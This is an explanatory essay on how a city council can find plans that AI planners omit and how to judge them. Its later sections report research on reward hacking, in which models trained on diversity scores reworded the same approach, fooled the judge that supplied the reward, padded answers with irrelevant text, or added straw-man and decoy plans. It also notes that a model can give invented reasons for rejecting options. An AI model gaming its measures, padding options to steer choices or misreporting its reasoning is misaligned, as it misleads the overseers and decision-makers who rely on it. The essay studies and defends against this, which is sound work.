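Ideas can be further apart and still leave out the ones people would have had. When the personas became more eccentric, the model's ideas moved away from the students' ideas but still formed clusters. Terwiesch and colleagues therefore also measured how far each student idea was from the nearest GPT-4o idea. Increasing the number of GPT-4o's ideas from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average distance by only about 12%, from 0.546 to 0.478, and the largest from 0.762 to 0.711. The average was still falling at 1,000 ideas. For research proposals, Zhong and colleagues found that matching levelled off well below the human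 level, even when they generated up to 17 times as many proposals.

### Five ways to search

A council could look for missing plans in five ways:

1. Have several people list options on their own before they see the AI system's plans.
2. Ask groups that the decision affects.
3. Negate each shared assumption and request a plan that fits the new situation.
4. State the goal differently and request plans for the new version.
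5. Include doing nothing as one of the plans.

The evidence for these is mostly indirect, and it is better for some of them than for others.

The fault-tree experiments give fairly strong support for listing options before reading the plans, because people who have seen an incomplete list are poor judges of what is missing from it. The Oklahoma experiment suggests using many people, since each participant found only a small part of the pooled list. They should work separately, and someone should ask them to continue after they think they have finished. They don't all need to be experts. Engelmann and Gettys found that graduate students also outperformed undergraduates on a problem outside the graduate students' field, and scored about twice as high on a test of thinking up unusual uses for objects. Their success may have come more from a general ability to think of alternatives than from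 knowing the subject.

Affected groups are a good source of the rare ideas that pooled models tend to miss. Asking them about their problems may be more useful than asking them for solutions. A nurse might explain that the last bus leaves before the night shift ends, and the AI system could then write a plan for later buses. In the product experiment, GPT-4o similarly solved problems that students had identified.

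Having the model play the nurse instead is a reasonable first step, since random personas did widen the range of product ideas. But Kim and colleagues also gave models a description of each human writer, including the writer's main argument and background, and asked for an essay from that person's point of view. Among essays that defended the same main argument, 41.0% of the human writers' supporting arguments were unique, compared with an average of 18.4% when one model wrote for different people. A model playing ten residents may therefore give much the same reasons ten times, and it has no information about a missing bus unless someone has written about it.

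The council can choose an assumption to negate from the assumption table, such as the shared one about driving. It could tell the system to suppose that the city can change how much people drive, and ask for a plan that does so. This is more likely to produce the missing kind of plan than asking for one that still works if driving grows, because the system could meet that request by adding more cameras.

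None of these studies tested negated assumptions, but the random design constraints and the topics that Zhong and colleagues assigned worked in a similar way. DeepSeek's proposals on automated research covered 36 different tasks without assigned topics and 125 when each agent had a topic, while the human papers covered 200. However, the topics hardly improved the match with human ideas. A model usually follows a direction it is given but may not find the best plan there, so the council should request several plans for each negated assumption.

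Restating the goal can help when the original wording points to one kind of solution. "Cut road deaths" suggests making the roads safer. "Let everyone reach work, school and the shops without risking their lives" also suggests bus services and homes near jobs. Bond, Carlson and Keeney found in experiments that people forget goals they care about. That is a reason to try several wordings, but the experiments don't show that new wordings lead to better plans. Someone should also check each new plan against the original goal, because a better bus service might make shopping easier without preventing many deaths.

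Doing nothing means continuing with existing policies. US agencies include this option in environmental reviews as a legal practice, which doesn't show that it uncovers missing plans. Its main advantage is that someone has to predict what will happen without a plan. That requires thinking about traffic, which someone could ignore when considering any of the five plans.

### Serious omissions and rejected options

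A thorough search could produce dozens of suggestions, and the planner may have been right to leave out most of them. The council should first check whether a suggestion is missing, using the same definition of an approach that it used for the rest of the set. Average-speed cameras, for example, would probably count as another form of enforcement rather than a new approach.

If the suggestion is new, reviewers should see it in the same format as the existing plans and with its source hidden, as when they rate frames. They should rate its chance of success separately from its overall quality. In the review of research proposals, AI proposals with no human counterpart received almost the same overall rating as the others (37.9 against 39.2), even though reviewers thought they were less likely to succeed.

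An automatic evaluator is risky for this job. Kim and colleagues tested six, including reward models trained on human preferences, on essays with common and unique arguments. All six favoured common arguments, although for one of them the preference among human essays was too small to rule out chance. Such an evaluator could remove the plans the search was meant to find. The number of people who suggest an option isn't a reliable guide to its quality either. The best action in the Oklahoma experiment was also one of the most common, but many of the arguments that only one person made could still be good.

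The council should also consider what the option would add to the other plans. Suppose driving in the example city will grow by 20% unless the council introduces a congestion charge, which would keep it at its present level. The charge alone would leave 100 deaths a year, missing the target of 90. But each of the five original plans would also miss the target on its own, and would meet it if combined with the charge. Leaving out the charge is therefore a serious omission, even though the charge would not meet the target by itself.

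Whether an omission is acceptable depends on the reason for it. If the city has no legal power to raise the driving age, an AI planner can reasonably leave that option out, and a lawyer can check the reason. If the planner leaves out a congestion charge because drivers would object, it has made a political choice that belongs to the council. Asking the planner why it omitted an option may not settle the matter, because a language model can give a plausible reason for rejecting an option it never considered. It is safer to check whether the reason is true.

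## What happens when planners are rewarded for diversity

A developer who wants more varied plans could use a diversity measure as a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a request, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Someone who can't train the model can instead try many prompts and keep the one whose plans score highest.

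A diversity measure that agrees with people on ordinary output can fail when planners are trained to score well on it. Ordinarily, plans with different approaches also tend to use different words, so different wording is some evidence of a different approach. But training favours whatever raises the score, and rewording a camera plan is much easier than working out a new one. A planner may therefore learn to reword the same plan, which researchers call reward hacking.

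Suppose a set's score is the average difference in wording between pairs of plans. In the road-deaths set, three of the ten pairs share an approach. If those pairs have a distance of 0.4 and the rest 0.8, the set scores 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.68. If a planner then replaces the ambulance plan with a fourth enforcement plan and rewords the enforcement plans until every pair in the set is 0.8 apart, the score rises to 0.80, although the number of approaches has fallen from three to two.

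### More varied wording, fewer approaches

Lee and colleagues found much the same pattern when they trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, on mathematics problems. One method they tested was DIVER, from *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), which gives a correct solution a bonus for differing from the model's other solutions in its text or equations. Its developers reported that they prevented reward hacking by capping the bonus and giving it only to correct solutions. Those precautions keep a model from giving up correctness for variety, but it can still write one correct method in several ways.

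DIVER maintained the text and equation diversity scores it rewarded, but the number of approaches fell. Text diversity rose between the 25th and 100th training steps, and 80.6% of that gain came from larger distances between solutions with the same approach. Equation diversity also rose mainly within approaches.

For the 3B model, 16 correct solutions contained an average of 2.30 distinct approaches before training. Across three training runs with different random seeds, the average fell to 1.71 with a reward for correctness alone, 1.61 with DIVER's text reward and 1.75 with its equation reward. The differences between these rewards are about as large as the variation between runs, so the text reward was not clearly worse than rewarding correctness alone, but it didn't prevent the drop. A reward for distance between embeddings did no better, at 1.69.

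### Rewarding a judge's count

Lee and colleagues tried rewarding the number of approaches directly, on the 3B model only, with a larger Qwen model as the judge. The judge sorted the correct solutions to each problem into groups, and each solution in a group of size n earned a bonus of 1/√n. Eight solutions in one group earn 2.8 in total, while two groups of four earn 4.0. The model also earns 4.0 if all eight solutions use the same approach but the judge mistakenly splits them into two groups of four.

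The researchers also tried a smoothed version of this bonus and a steeper one, 1/n. They then counted approaches with both the Qwen judge and GPT-5.2, which had not been used in training.

| Training | Approaches according to GPT-5.2 | Approaches according to the Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 2.03 |
| Correctness only | 1.79 | 1.70 |
| Judge's bonus, 1/√n | 1.43 | 1.66 |
| Judge's bonus, smoothed | 1.50 | 1.79 |
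| Judge's bonus, 1/n | 1.49 | 1.71 |

With the 1/√n bonus, coverage fell by 38% according to GPT-5.2 but only 18% according to the judge that supplied the reward. Training with any of the three bonuses also produced fewer approaches, by GPT-5.2's count, than training for correctness alone.

The Qwen judge's counts were also hardly higher after training with the diversity bonus than after correctness-only training. The evidence of reward hacking is that GPT-5.2 counted fewer approaches than Qwen after training with any version of the bonus, although it had counted more before training and after correctness-only training. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to write solutions that only the Qwen judge counted as different, though they acknowledge that a larger model might behave differently.

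### Studies that report gains

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* is much more encouraging. Its method, DARLING, multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that a classifier labels as different from it, so an unusual but bad answer gets a low reward.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 5.28 distinct answers on open-ended requests. The average fell to 2.08 after training for quality alone, but was 5.49 after training with DARLING, which also rewards diversity. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the corresponding averages were 2.95, 2.31 and 4.26. Both DARLING models also scored higher on quality than the models trained only for quality, as judged mostly by other language models.

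One classifier supplied the reward and another counted these answers, but both were trained on the same human labels. They may therefore share mistakes, which makes this a weaker check than using a judge from another company with its own definition.

The printed examples suggest that the gain is partly real. When asked for one shop that sells leather wallets, the 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" four times. After DARLING training, it named Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again with a different explanation. Naming three shops instead of one is an improvement, but the DARLING researchers also count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct, even though the user had asked not to hear the reasoning.

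In mathematics, DARLING's main measure of variety is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. At k = 128, DARLING beat correctness-only training by 7.6 percentage points on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 10.2 on a 14-billion-parameter one. Lee and colleagues varied the number of approaches in solution sets of equal size and confirmed that more approaches can raise pass@k. But pass@k can also rise without any new approach. If a model's chance of solving a hard problem improves from 1% to 2% per attempt, its pass@128 rises from 72% to 92%. In the judge-reward experiment, two of the three bonuses led to a higher pass@32 than correctness-only training, even though GPT-5.2 counted fewer approaches.

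The DARLING reward for mathematics also uses a finer definition of difference. The language model that labelled its training examples was told to call two solutions different if they shared a general approach but differed in crucial intermediate steps. Lee and colleagues would usually put such solutions in the same group.

*Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is harder to reconcile with Lee and colleagues' work because Hu's team also rewarded correct solutions that a judge placed in small groups. They trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For one of them, they compared the correct solutions among 32 attempts with lists of known human methods for 20 competition problems. After training, the model covered more of these methods on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five known methods, up from two.

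| Study | Measure of variety in mathematics | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Approaches in 16 correct solutions, counted by a separate judge | The untrained model and correctness-only training |
| DARLING | Chance that at least one attempt is correct | The untrained model and correctness-only training |
| Hu and colleagues | Known human methods found in 32 attempts | The model before this training |

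These results don't directly contradict each other. The human check by Hu and colleagues doesn't include a model trained for correctness alone, so it can't separate the effect of rewarding rare methods from the effect of further training. It also fixes the number of attempts, whereas Lee and colleagues fix the number of correct solutions. A model that solves more problems therefore has more chances to show a known method in Hu's test but not in Lee's. The models and the details of the rewards also differed, and a judge's reward may well work better on a 7-billion-parameter model than on a 3-billion-parameter one. Finding out would require running both tests on the same trained models.

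### Rewording the prompt

Prompts can also raise a diversity score more than they raise the number of ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics, first with a plain request and then with five rewordings meant to increase variety. In one rewording, they told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and in another, they told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something else.

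Effective rank, a close relative of the Vendi score, measures the spread of the embeddings by estimating how many directions the answers vary in. With the poet prompt, the effective rank of the pooled answers rose from 43.7 to 120.2. Longer answers can't explain the increase, because the poet prompt made the typical answer about a quarter shorter.

A language model then labelled the main idea of each answer in a sample. The effective number of ideas was 3.34 for the plain request, 3.99 for the poet prompt and 3.97 for the prompt to avoid the usual answer. Neither increase was statistically significant. The embedding score nearly tripled, but the measured increase in ideas was small at most.

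The prompts may still have helped. Among classified answers, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. An idea counted only if it appeared in at least ten of the 100 sampled answers, and the share of answers without such an idea rose from 20% to roughly 40%. Some of those answers could contain new ideas too rare to count, so a council should read the unclassified plans before deciding that a prompt has failed.

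### Padding with plans nobody would choose

A planner can also raise its diversity score by adding worthless material. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a model that was rewarded for both a correct final answer and diversity. It learned to give the answer and then add irrelevant text. When the researchers gave less diversity credit to responses unrelated to the question, the model added superficially related text instead. The problem disappeared when a reward model scored the whole response.

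Planners can also pad a set with whole plans, and humans did this long before AI systems. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, describes the practice in memoir excerpts in Time's *Special Section*. A typical government department, if forced to present options, would put "two absurd alternatives as straw men" on either side of the one it preferred. A president who knew nothing could satisfy the departments by always choosing Option Two. Kissinger competed with those departments for influence, so his account may be unfair to them. Even so, adding absurd plans would raise the score on almost any diversity measure, because they tend to be very different from sensible plans and from each other.

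A decoy is a subtler problem. It resembles another plan but is slightly worse, which makes the better one look attractive. In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported that adding a decoy made people more likely to choose the option it resembled. If people just picked their favourite, an extra option could never make an existing one more popular. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin later found that the effect mostly depends on describing options by numbers and often disappears when people see pictures or try the products. Plans usually come with tables of costs and benefits, so decoys may be more likely to work with them.

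Suppose an AI system pads the road-deaths set with two more plans. The numbers are invented.

| Plan | Approach | Lives saved a year | Cost (millions) | Relies on fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Speed cameras | Enforcement | 20 | 5 | Yes |
| B. "Smart enforcement corridors" | Enforcement | 20 | 6 | Yes |
| C. Police patrols | Enforcement | 15 | 7 | Yes |
| D. Rebuilt junctions | Road layout | 12 | 9 | No |
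| E. Faster ambulances | Medical care | 11 | 6 | No |
| G. Ban on all private cars | Less driving | 60 | 2 | Yes |
| H. One safety leaflet per home | Information | 1 | 0.1 | No |

The seven plans contain five approaches. If the city has no power to ban private cars and wants to save at least five lives a year, G and H are unusable and three approaches remain.

The next step is to remove dominated plans. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If the council considers only lives and cost, the cameras dominate B, C, D and E, so only one approach is left. If the council also prefers to avoid fines, D and E are no longer dominated and the count returns to three. The number of real alternatives can be five, three or one, depending on which plans the council removes and what it cares about.

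Removing dominated plans first would leave only the ban and the leaflet, both unusable, because the impossible ban dominates all five original plans on lives and cost. The leaflet passes a dominance test because no other plan is as cheap, so the council also needs a minimum standard.

A dominated plan can still be worth keeping. Patrols are worse than cameras on every listed criterion where the two differ, but they would still work if a court barred automated fines. The difference between 11 and 12 lives is too small to rely on if both are rough predictions. Labeling a plan as dominated, and saying which plan dominates it, is safer than deleting it.

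An absurd version of an option can also make it harder to notice that a reasonable version is missing. Someone checking whether the set includes a plan to reduce driving would find the ban, and might stop looking for a congestion charge.

Developers can also apply a minimum standard during training. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) rewards diversity only in responses above a quality threshold and penalises excessive length, the wrong language and formatting errors. This should discourage straw men and irrelevant text. It is less likely to stop a planner from submitting five versions of the same good camera plan, since each would meet the threshold.

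### Safeguards and their limits

**Undisclosed measures.** Keeping the measure out of the prompt prevents a planner from following it as an instruction, but offers little protection once the score is used in training. In the judge-reward experiment, the prompt only asked the model to solve the problem step by step. The reward changed the model's solutions even though the model never saw the judge's definition of an approach.

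A better rule is to keep one measure out of both training and the choice of prompts. The measure becomes less reliable if people repeatedly use it to choose prompts. If someone tries 20 equally good prompts and the scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1, about the variation between training runs in the study by Lee and colleagues, the best of the 20 will score about 0.19 above average by chance. Keeping the measure secret also prevents the council from disputing its definition, so the evaluator should publish it after the test and use a new one next time.

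**Separate judges.** GPT-5.2 detected a loss of approaches that the Qwen judge largely missed. If two judges begin to disagree more as training continues, that is a good reason to stop and read the plans. As with ordinary output, agreement between them doesn't prove that they are right. GPT-5.2's 85% agreement with human labels was measured on ordinary solutions, so its accuracy could be lower on solutions from a model trained against a similar judge.

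In human spot checks, people should compare whole sets from before and after the training or prompt change, in random order and without knowing which is which. They should also say which plans they would seriously consider, since a plan no one would choose can easily pass a test of difference. If 5% of sets contain padding, a checker who reads 20 sets has only a 64% chance of seeing a padded one, and must read 59 to have a 95% chance. People also disagree about borderline cases, as the annotators of the mathematical solutions did on a fifth of the pairs, so spot checks are better at catching a collapse from three approaches to one than a fall from 1.8 to 1.5. If developers use the checkers' ratings as the next reward, they will need new checkers who look for different things.
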